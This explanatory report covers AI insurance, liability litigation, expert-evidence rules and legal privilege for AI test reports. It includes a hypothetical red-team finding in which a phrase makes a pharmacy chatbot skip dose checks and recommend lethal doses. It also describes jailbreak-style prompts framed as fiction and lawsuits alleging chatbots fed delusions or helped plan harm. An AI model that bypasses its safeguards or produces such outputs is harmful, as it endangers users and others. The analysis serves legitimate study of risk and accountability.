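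A shared incident database would help insurers price AI risk. Trout and colleagues want each entry to include the model and product version, the type of harm, the estimated loss, any known cause and the surviving logs. They say that US law already allows insurers to pool claims data and that the main obstacle is competition, because an insurer with private data can price risks that its rivals can't. But they argue that hoarding AI data brings little advantage because it goes out of date within months.

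If that is right, pooled data goes out of date just as fast. The case for a database is stronger for severity than for frequency. How often a chatbot gives a wrong dose depends on the model version, but the cost of treating and compensating a poisoned customer does not. Five years of claims could therefore give a usable severity table even if every failure rate calculated from them were obsolete.

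Voluntary reporting will probably leave out near misses, since companies gain little from publicizing them. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits, and they want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. The EU's AI Act already requires some of these reports, but much of the data will go only to the authorities.

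### Demand and insurability

Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people with a say in their companies' insurance, 100 in each of the six largest insurance markets. More than 90% said they saw a need for cover against generative-AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. Their report, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, was written for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body.

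The February 2025 survey included only businesses that already used generative AI and had recently bought insurance. Its question about price also used a low threshold. For a company that pays $30,000 for its existing policies, 10% is $3,000, far below the $19,500 in the pharmacy example. More than 60% of medium and large firms believed that their current insurance covered them, so some may not want to pay extra until an insurer denies a claim.

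Demand was strongest among heavy users and companies that had already had serious failures. This is a warning sign of adverse selection, in which the customers most likely to claim are also the most likely to buy. If half of an insurer's customers cost it $5,000 each a year and the other half cost $15,000 each, it can break even by charging everyone $10,000. Once the safer customers realize they are overpaying and leave, the insurer has to charge the rest $15,000. A test that could distinguish the two groups would prevent this, even if it didn't measure either group's loss rate very accurately.

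Jia and colleagues also assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability, which derive from Berliner's 1982 work. They found three main problems: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the insurer's difficulty in finding out what the customer knows about its own risk. Legal and social obstacles are less serious. They expect losses to become frequent enough in the medium term for insurers to learn from them. They describe their ratings as inherently subjective. The rating for average loss is perhaps the most open to doubt, because it is based on how large losses could be, not on claims.

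Underwriters may overestimate how well their policyholders manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of members of the Lloyd's Market Association, nearly all of them underwriters, in which almost half thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and questions, and a business can manage a simple chatbot adequately without any system for governing agents. Underwriters may also have picked better-run customers, although Trout and colleagues doubt this explains the whole gap.

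### Exclusions and specialist cover

Most AI risk currently falls under policies that do not mention AI, which insurers call silent coverage. In March 2026, Trout and colleagues estimated that silent coverage made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. The estimate can only be rough, since they also report that many insurers have no data on their exposure.

Insurers have begun to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office filed standard wording, effective January 2026, that lets US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. The standard wording defines generative AI broadly enough to cover a program that drafts text and an agent that moves money, although their risks are very different.

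The gap could be serious for the pharmacy chain. Typical general liability, product liability and cyber policies give only limited cover for bodily injury caused by AI, according to a summary in Jia and colleagues' report, adapted from the broker Aon. If the chain's insurer adds the new exclusion, the chain loses that cover under its general liability policy. A customer who took a wrong dose could then win in court against a company with no insurance to pay the award.

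*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps the market by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, policy types and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position, and resolved most disagreements by discussion. The study found that insurers were sorting AI risks by type. For example, Munich Re emphasizes declining model performance, while Armilla, a specialist backed by Lloyd's syndicates, emphasizes false outputs and wider liability.

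The map shows what insurers advertise rather than what they would pay. The coders counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, without seeing the contract, so Leung and colleagues treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound. Many of the 55 threats also overlap, so the map is more useful for seeing where cover is missing than for calculating what share of AI risk is covered.

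Specialist AI policies offer limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times as much. To control correlated losses, they recommend that insurers exclude failures that originate in the underlying model, such as a defect that affects everyone who uses it. Leung and colleagues likewise consider dependence on a few models the only truly new insurability problem.

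That exclusion would be hard to apply. When the chain's chatbot gives a wrong dose, the fault may lie in the model, in the chain's instructions to it, or in an outdated drug database that it consulted. A claims adjuster could run the customer's question on the model alone and see whether the error recurs. The adjuster would need the chain's logs and access to the same model version, which the provider may have retired. The provider may also hold some of the evidence, and the chain may sue the provider if the model is at fault, so an insurer that depends on the provider's data should want its own copy.

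### Cover that pays when performance falls

Insurers can avoid arguments about cause by tying payment to a measurement. Munich Re's aiSure policy, which covers AI providers and the businesses that use their systems, pays when measured performance falls below an agreed level. According to Jia and colleagues, Munich Re's experts first examine the system, and its error rate helps set the price. When the policyholder's own business loses money, the failure itself can trigger payment without a lawsuit. Leung and colleagues date the product to 2018 and say it mainly targets model drift, in which a system becomes less accurate because the data it receives in use have come to differ from its training data.

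The test result then determines both the price and the payout, so the sample has to be large. Suppose a policy pays if a system gets more than 5% of a quarterly sample wrong, and the true error rate is 3%. With 100 answers in the sample, chance alone would trigger a payment in about 8% of quarters, and at least one payment in about 29% of years. With 1,000 answers, the chance is below 0.1% a quarter. The insurer and the customer also need to agree in advance on how to choose the answers, because a customer that has lost money would benefit from a sample full of difficult questions.

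Unlike drift, a mid-policy update replaces the model that the insurer priced. If the update raises the true error rate from 3% to 5.5%, a sample of 1,000 answers has about a 73% chance of triggering payment in the next quarter. Other policyholders that received the same update and suffered the same decline would probably claim in that quarter too.

An insurer could require customers to keep using the version it tested, but only until the provider withdraws that version. It could suspend cover until a new test, which would leave customers uninsured just when their risk has changed. Or it could cover updates and charge for the correlated risk. Even then, a trigger based on the total error rate would miss some bad updates. A new model might make fewer mistakes overall but give more wrong doses, and the policy would pay nothing.

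This kind of cover suits losses that rise steadily with the number of errors, such as the cost of correcting misread invoices. It is much less useful to a company worried about a single very large claim.

### Prices based on what agents do

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing each task from the record of an agent's actions, which they call a trace. Their method sorts the actions into types such as reading, writing and deleting, then scores them on five features, including how hard they are to reverse and how much they could affect. An action that changes nothing scores zero. The method combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the loss, *L*. The premium is

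*P* = (1 + *θ*) E[*L*] + *λ* CVaR₉₅(*L*),

where E[*L*] is the expected loss, CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and the insurer chooses *θ* and *λ*. Suppose a task has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying a database worth $50,000. The expected loss is $50, and because all of it falls in the worst 5% of cases, the average there is $1,000. With *θ* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.05, the premium is $60 + $50 = $110. If the agent takes the same actions on a test copy worth $500, the premium is $1.10. An insurer that knew only which model the customer used would charge both the same.

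In a simulation, pricing from traces and customer details reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. Under flat prices, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers underpaid by as much as $55,000. But the researchers' own rules generated the losses, so the result mainly shows that the method can recover differences they built in. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels from these rules without changes, which makes the rules plausible but is not a substitute for data from actual claims.

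The evidence from real traces is more modest. On 5,000 records of coding agents, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A more complex model reached 68%, but Xu and colleagues preferred the score because a customer or claims adjuster can see how it works. That is a reasonable trade, particularly if the price could later come up in a dispute.

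The same records can also help prevent losses. Before an agent takes an irreversible step, the system compares the cost of a human review with the claims the review would probably prevent. In the database example, a $20 review is worthwhile if it would stop more than 40% of such accidents. On 1,000 real coding traces, these controls cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, although the dollar amounts again came from rules.

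After a model update, trace-based pricing has an advantage over a quarterly accuracy test because it scores every action. The insurer may notice, before anyone loses money, that an agent has started deleting more files. But the insurer calibrated the link between scores and losses on the old model, and recalibrating it from actual losses can take a long time. If losses rise from one in 1,000 tasks to two in 1,000, an insurer that accepts a 4% risk of a false alarm needs about 9,000 tasks for a 79% chance of detecting the increase. A large company's agents might complete that many tasks in a day, while a small firm's might take several years.

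Xu and colleagues put losses from a shared update into a separate layer of cover, because adding customers does not average those losses out. They also restrict the method to agents with a defined job and limited permissions, because an agent that can do anything produces no set of comparable tasks. They conclude that a general-purpose agent is not insurable as such. A developer's release test usually concerns a general-purpose system of this kind.

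### Whether insurers reduce the risk

Trout and colleagues expect insurers to make AI safer as well as pay for its failures, because a business will add safeguards if doing so lowers its premium. They acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers have reduced harm in this way, partly because criminals may prefer insured victims. But they cite a German survey in which, over four years, losses rose by about 70% among businesses with cyber insurance and by 250% across the economy. They add that the best cyber insurers consistently pay out a much smaller share of their premiums than the average insurer does.

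Neither comparison is conclusive, because businesses that buy insurance may already be more careful, and an insurer can reduce its payouts by turning away risky customers, who then carry the same risk without cover. The doubters' point about criminals applies to only some AI losses. Insurance might encourage someone to attack a company's payment agent, but a pharmacy's policy would rarely lead anyone to take a wrong dose. A comparison of similar customers before and after an insurer required a particular safeguard would be more convincing. The monitoring that Trout and colleagues propose could supply the data.

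### Catastrophic losses

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb losses in the low tens of billions of dollars from AI catastrophes, with some strain. They expect almost no private cover for losses above about $50 billion. Their examples include AI-enabled bioterrorism and the loss of control over an advanced system.

One proposal for these risks is an insurer owned jointly by the frontier developers, with the government covering losses the insurer could not pay. US nuclear power is insured similarly. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry shares about $13 billion, and the government backs them both. A joint insurer with so few members could not spread losses widely. Its main benefit might be to give each developer a financial reason to inspect the others. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, could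 add some capital, but investors would not buy them without an estimate of the risk.

Developers' release tests are most relevant to insurance when the developer is the customer and the policy covers the hazards it tests for. But a finding that the developer "could not rule out" a hazard doesn't give the insurer an annual probability. A $100 billion catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 million a year if its annual probability is one in 1,000, but only $1 million if it is one in 100,000.

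## How courts use test records

A developer's statement that it "could not rule out" a hazard is of little use to an insurer, but a plaintiff's lawyer may use it in several ways. Suppose a customer of the pharmacy chain takes a wrong dose on the chatbot's advice and sues both the chain and the developer of the underlying model. Her lawyer obtains a report, written a month before the model's release, in which testers found wrong doses in 50 of 10,000 answers. The lawyer might use the report to argue that the developer knew of the danger, that a safer design was available, that the developer did not take reasonable care, or that the model caused the injury. It is strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger, but very weak evidence that the model caused this customer's injury.

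### Four uses of one report

To prove knowledge, the lawyer has to show who read the report and when, but not that the figure of 50 was right. The report can serve as a warning even if the test was badly designed. The hearsay rule generally stops a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that the statement is true, but not from using it only to show that the reader had notice.

In many US states, a plaintiff who blames a product's design must identify a reasonable alternative design. Suppose the developer also ran the 10,000 questions with a filter that checks doses against a drug database, and the wrong doses fell from 50 to 5. The relative risk without the filter is 10, so the filter would probably have prevented this injury if the customer's question resembled the test questions. The developer may reply that the filter also blocked 300 correct answers. Unless the testers counted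 those as well as the harmful answers, neither side can tell whether the filter was worth using.

A comparison made before the release helps a plaintiff more than the next version's better scores, because Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars her from using precautions adopted after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. She may still use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

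The report helps the developer show that it took reasonable care if its staff read the report, fixed the fault and tested again. If they read it and did nothing, the report helps the plaintiff argue that the developer did not take reasonable care.

To prove that the model caused her injury, a plaintiff needs the transcript of her chat much more than the test report. The report may show that the model is wrong one time in ten, but if she misread a correct answer, the model did not cause her injury.

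### Allegations and rulings

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app caused the death.

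The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and their complaint draws on the company's own tests. It alleges that the model GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single message, but only about three quarters when OpenAI later tested whole conversations. These figures support the argument that a careful company would have tested conversations from the start. They are weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew at the time, because OpenAI published the lower figure after Adam's death. OpenAI denies that it caused the death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

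Plaintiffs in newer suits make a wide range of allegations. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents plaintiffs, announced three negligence suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a further case, in which a plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and wrote her a plan to murder him.

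In the case closest to the pharmacy example, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to taper off the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A transcript could establish what the chatbot recommended. The parents would also need medical evidence that the taper caused her death, which no model evaluation can supply.

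In a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Tests of how well the company's monitoring detects plans for violence would bear directly on whether it could have known. They cannot settle whether it had a duty to warn, which is a question of law.

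Another group of suits follows the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which left eight victims dead and 27 people injured. Thirty new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Proctor's *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the California court in September to dismiss the suits, and that its lawyers argued any case belongs in British Columbia. The province's government has also sued, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

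In early December, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the shooter's conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026). The ruling concerns access to evidence and does not decide whether OpenAI is responsible. The conversations can show what the shooter and ChatGPT wrote, but to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about them, the plaintiffs would need internal records, such as automated alerts and reviewers' notes.

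In August 2025, in one of the few AI cases to produce a jury verdict, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility and the driver the rest. Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer. A ChatGPT user could not recover records this way, because OpenAI keeps them on its own servers.

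### Why claims fail before trial

In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng describe a "Catch-22" in which a claimant must give a specific reason for wanting the developer's records but often cannot do so without having seen them. The paper lists seven things that developers usually have and claimants lack: access to the model, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. Many of the cases it reviews were settled or dismissed before a court considered the substance of the claim. The cases are illustrations rather than a random sample, so they cannot show how often lack of access defeats a good claim.

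Two criminal cases discussed in the paper, both involving the DNA analysis program TrueAllele, resemble a dispute over a developer's safety tests. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused to give the defendant the source code. It considered the published method, expert testimony and validation studies sufficient. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court granted access to the code, noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies.

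The defense in *Pickett* could also cite an earlier audit of a similar program, FST. The audit had found that FST's code left out some weakly informative data, which could make a suspect look guiltier. Nobody could have learned this from the published method. Few people injured by a chatbot will have a comparable audit to cite, and a court may be less willing to order a company to disclose its code in a suit for damages than in a case where a defendant's liberty is at stake.

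Defendants can also argue that the AI system didn't make the decision. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), immigration officials described their software as a way to display applicants' information, and the court did not order disclosure of the officer's working notes or risk indicators. Officials had deleted the software's spreadsheets daily. UnitedHealth made a similar argument about a model used in decisions on care for elderly patients, but the argument hurt the company. Its policies promised that physicians would make those decisions, and the court let the contract claims proceed based on that promise.

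Public reports put that model's error rate at roughly 90%. The plaintiffs took the figure from denials that patients had appealed, and few patients appeal, so it is weak evidence of how often the model was wrong overall. But the plaintiffs can win the contract claim without knowing the model's error rate.

Even when a court grants access, the form of access limits what the claimant can find. In the *New York Times* copyright suit, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the publishers' lawyers could search its training data. After more than 150 hours of work, the programs and results on one machine were lost, and each side blamed the other. The publishers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements, a request OpenAI called unreasonable. The court appears to have settled on searches for web addresses and six-word sequences, which could miss paraphrased articles.

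Cen and colleagues propose a test for such disputes. The court considers disclosure only if the claimant can't prove the case with what she has but could prove it with everything the developer has. It then divides the benefit of the request, measured by what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access on her own, by the risk. Finally, it compares the result with the same ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the alleged harm.

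Suppose the injured pharmacy customer asks for a full copy of the model. Building an equivalent would cost her $50 million, and disclosure puts $1 billion of the developer's business at risk, so the ratio of benefit to risk is 0.05. The minimum disclosure might be her chat log and supervised runs of the same version, with a benefit of $200,000 and a risk of $400,000. The request for a full copy fails because its ratio is lower than the 0.5 for the minimum disclosure.

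The arithmetic depends heavily on the developer's own estimate of its risk, and it doesn't work if nobody can recreate the evidence, as with a deleted log. The paper's point about substitutes is more useful. A developer that won't hand over its code might offer internal test results and supervised testing instead, which is a good reason to preserve test records in a form outsiders can use.

### Rule 702 and three kinds of test

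Once the plaintiff has the records, her expert must satisfy the judge under Rule 702. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court gave judges five factors to consider: whether others can test the method, what its error rate is, whether it has been peer reviewed, whether there are standards for carrying it out, and whether specialists accept it. Judges may weigh these factors flexibly.

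| Factor | Benchmark score | Adversarial finding | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testability | Others can rerun it with the same questions, settings and model version | Others can replay the prompts on the same version | Human experts can mark the same answers |
| Error rate | Sampling error, plus mistakes in the answer key | How often a replay fails, and how often a "success" was harmless | Missed harms and false alarms, counted separately |
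| Peer review | Reviewers may know the benchmark but not this run | Scarce, since publishing an attack can help attackers | A review in one field may not carry over to another |
| Standards | A fixed script and scoring rule | A log of every attempt, including the failures | A written rubric and a fixed grader version |
| Acceptance | For comparing models | For finding faults, much less for counting them | As a labor-saving method, with human checks |

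A benchmark score will often do well on these factors and still be the wrong evidence. Suppose the pharmacy chain's expert testifies that the model scored 95% on a medical exam. The exam questions are complete and clearly worded, while the customer's question left out her weight and misspelled the drug. In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, written for judges, Baker and Hobart (2025) recommend asking whether the model was designed for the use at issue in the case. Nick Dellefave, a litigator who has summarized the guide's advice on admitting evidence, adds that lawyers should ask whether the error rate comes from the relevant local population. He expects courts to consider each application separately, so a ruling that admits a benchmark for one application may do little to get it admitted for another.

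A judge weighing an adversarial finding should look at how closely the attack resembles what happened. If the plaintiff's expert got a wrong dose on the four-hundredth attempt, after disguising the request as a scene from a novel, the finding is weak evidence about a customer who asked once in plain words. Rerunning the customer's actual question would produce much more relevant evidence. The expert also can't report "one failure in 400" as a rate if he or she adjusted each attempt in response to the previous one.

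An automated grader (a second AI model that marks the answers) can mark most answers correctly and still greatly overstate how many are harmful. Suppose 50 of 10,000 answers are harmful. The grader catches 90% of these, or 45, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,950, or 199. It flags 244 answers in total, nearly five times the true number of harmful ones, although it marked 98% of all answers correctly. An expert who told the jury only that the grader was "98% accurate" would seriously mislead them.

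An expert who knows both error rates can correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of harms caught − false-alarm rate) = (2.44% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 0.5%.

But a small error in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the estimated rate of harm. If the false-alarm rate is 1.5%, the true rate of harm is about 1.1%, and if it is 2.4%, the true rate of harm is only about 0.05%. Having people check 1,000 harmless answers would still leave the false-alarm rate uncertain by almost a percentage point in either direction. The expert would need people to check many more, or could have them review all 244 flagged answers and a sample of the rest.

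### AI output without an expert

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI system, but it does not clearly apply when a non-expert witness presents the system's output. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 was meant to close this gap, but it is not in force. The judiciary's rule-makers published a first version for comment in August 2025. It would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported in May that most commenters found that term too broad. The committee revised the proposal to cover "artificial intelligence" but held it for further study. According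 to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

The revised draft would usually require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. Under the draft note, judges would ask whether the system has worked in circumstances similar to the case, what records it keeps, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have had access.

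The rule would matter less in AI injury cases than its subject suggests. The pharmacy customer offers her transcript to prove what the chatbot wrote, not to have the jury trust the chatbot as an expert. A grader's marks are different, because "this answer is medically dangerous" is the kind of opinion a doctor would give. The revised draft would cover those marks if a technician with no medical training simply printed them out.

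### Whether a passed test proves reasonable care

A developer that passed a recognized evaluation can credibly argue that it took reasonable care. Specialists chose the test before anyone knew about an injury, while a jury judges the case with hindsight. Developers also have less reason to pay for expensive outside tests if passing counts for nothing in court.

US courts have long held that following common practice is evidence of care but does not prove it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats with no working radios to receive weather warnings lost their barges in a storm. Most of their competitors had not adopted radios either, but the appeals court still held the tugs' owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law, a court should likewise consider compliance with safety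 statutes and regulations but may still find the product defective. It would be odd for courts to give more weight to compliance with a voluntary benchmark than to compliance with a statute.

A formula from a later opinion by the same judge, Learned Hand, helps explain how much a passed test should count. It is reasonable to expect a precaution if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the loss, *L*. Suppose the pharmacy chain could prevent chatbot errors on children's doses by paying $30,000 for extra tests and repairs. If a serious injury has a 10% chance of happening in a year and would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $100,000, so the chain should pay for the tests and repairs.

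Now suppose the chatbot has passed a recognized evaluation that covered children's doses well enough to justify lowering the probability to 1%. The expected loss is then $10,000, and the chain can reasonably decline. If the evaluation covered only adults, the probability stays at 10% and the certificate doesn't justify declining. Courts should therefore give a passed test a lot of weight for the hazards it examined and almost none for others. They should also give it less weight if the developer trained the model on the test questions or knew of a fault the test missed.

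Compliance can be a stronger defense if a legislature makes it one, as some states may do with AI certificates, or if federal law displaces state claims. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that federal law can displace state claims over medical devices that have gone through the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding approval process.

### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) makes reasonable care much less important. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

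The directive also weakens the Catch-22. Once a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. In US federal court, by contrast, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only after finding that the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them.

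A court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A developer that fails a legally required test can therefore face a presumption against it, but there is no presumption in its favor if it passes.

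Under the state-of-the-art defense, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A clean release test is not enough to prove this, because it shows only that the developer's own testers did not find the defect. If a published method would have exposed it, the developer cannot rely on never having tried that method. The relevant period continues after release for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for instance by supplying updates. Member states may remove the defense under certain conditions.

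The directive still does not cover many losses caused by AI. It compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to certain property and data. A solar company that loses contracts because of false search results would have to rely on other law. The directive's preamble also states that information is not itself a product. A chatbot company may argue that a wrong dose is only information, and the claimant will reply that the defect is in the software that produced it. The judge in *Garcia* made a similar distinction between the app and the ideas it expressed.

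Under the directive, a developer can owe the same compensation whether or not it knew of a fault, so it has less reason to avoid looking for faults. The proposal to treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity would have the same effect.

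## Who may see the results

Even a developer that looks hard for faults must decide whom to tell. Suppose a month before release, a tester finds a phrase that makes the model behind the pharmacy chain's chatbot skip its dose checks. When a question contains the phrase, the model recommends a lethal dose in 30 of 100 tries. The tester's report gives the phrase, the replies, the failure rate and the model version. It also explains how the checks work and advises the company to delay the launch.

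The engineers need all of this to repair the fault, but other readers need only some of it. The parts also carry different risks if they spread.

| Part of the report | Who else needs it | Risk if it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase and the replies | An expert who has to reproduce the failure in court | A poisoner could use the phrase |
| The full set of test questions | Anyone checking the quality of the test | Later models may train on the questions |
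| The failure rate and model version | The regulator, the insurer and the pharmacy chain | Lawsuits and bad publicity |
| How the dose checks work | An outside evaluator | Rivals learn a trade secret, and attackers learn what to aim at |
| The advice to delay | The regulator and an injured customer | A jury may conclude that the developer knew of the danger |

Leaked questions can make a later model look safer than it is. If 500 of a test's 1,000 prompts leak and the next model learns to refuse only those, the test will show a failure rate of 1% when the true rate is 2%. An insurer that relied on the result would charge about half what it should.

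Keeping the results secret also does harm. If the pharmacy chain and the public don't know about a fault in the chatbot, the chain has no reason to switch it off and the public can't hold the developer to account for releasing it.

### Company lawyers

US law gives the developer's lawyers two main ways to keep a document out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared because of expected litigation. Both depend on why the document was created, so a company cannot protect a report just by sending a copy to a lawyer.

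A report with several purposes is hard to protect from disclosure, because each business purpose is a reason the company would have written it anyway. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains that many courts grant attorney-client privilege only if legal advice was the predominant purpose. Work-product protection is usually easier to get, because preparing for litigation only has to moderately outweigh the report's other purposes.

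Ordinary release tests will probably qualify for neither. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity, a company can rarely claim to expect a lawsuit over its defenses before they have failed. The health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits from the two years before its 2015 data breach. The court refused to protect them because they were "normal business functions performed on a regular basis", even though Premera had put lawyers in charge of them. A developer that tests every new model is in a similar position. It could reply that AI companies already face many lawsuits and can reasonably expect more, but it would still have to show that it would not have run the tests without that expectation.

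Tests that lawyers commission to answer a legal question have a better chance of being privileged. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, gives the example of testing a hiring model for bias so that lawyers can advise on discrimination law. No court had ruled on privilege for AI red teaming when the paper was written. It recommends separate tests for legal and business purposes, ideally run by different teams. The retailer Target separated its investigations this way after a data breach, and a court protected the one its lawyers directed.

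Privilege protects the document but not the facts in it. The injured customer's lawyer can still ask the tester under oath whether the model recommended lethal doses, even if the tester learned this only from a privileged report.

### The Capital One report

The best-known ruling on such reports came after a data breach at the bank Capital One, which affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank discovered the breach on July 19, 2019, and hired a law firm the next day. On July 24, the law firm hired the cybersecurity company Mandiant to investigate under the firm's direction. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report.

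A magistrate judge ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report in May 2020, and a district judge upheld the order in June. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) sets out the two-part test that the court applied. To withhold the report, the bank had to show that litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote it, and that the report would not have existed in essentially the same form without the prospect of that litigation. Capital One met the first condition but not the second.

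Before the breach, the bank had a contract with Mandiant for the same services. It paid for the investigation from a "business critical" budget and later relabeled it as a legal expense. The report also went to about fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm, according to the law firm Willkie (2020).

The judges treated this sharing as evidence that the bank had wanted the report for business reasons from the start. They did not treat it as a waiver, which is the loss of a protection a document once had. A report written for a developer's engineers, a regulator and an insurer would give a plaintiff much the same argument, even if every reader promised to keep it secret.

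Capital One objected that the ruling would push companies to hire an unfamiliar investigator after a breach, or to stop arranging for an investigator in advance. The district judge answered that companies could use different vendors, scopes of work or teams. That is a fair answer for a large bank, but it is less satisfactory for testing frontier models, because few people can do the work and a second team would have to repeat much of it.

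Courts have protected some of these reports from disclosure but not others. In 2017, a court protected a report on a breach at Experian, whose lawyers gave the company's own response team only a redacted version. In 2021, another court refused to protect an analysis of a breach at the law firm Clark Hill, which had shared the analysis with its technical staff and the FBI. In response to that ruling, Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* called on Congress to create a new privilege for investigations after a breach.

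### How the pursuit of privilege changes reports

Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer recalled getting written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in fewer than 25% afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

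When investigators did write reports, lawyers often changed the wording. One former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to describe a server as vulnerable. Several lawyers kept all recommendations out of reports. If an investigator recommended nine repairs and the client made only three, the six it skipped could help a plaintiff prove negligence after the next attack.

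The lawyers had some good reasons for caution. In one case, a chief executive immediately decided that the attackers had got in through the technology director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the attack had begun before anyone compromised that computer. A written first guess like this could mislead a jury. But forbidding a final report doesn't correct a wrong guess, and makes it harder for the company's own staff to learn how the attack happened.

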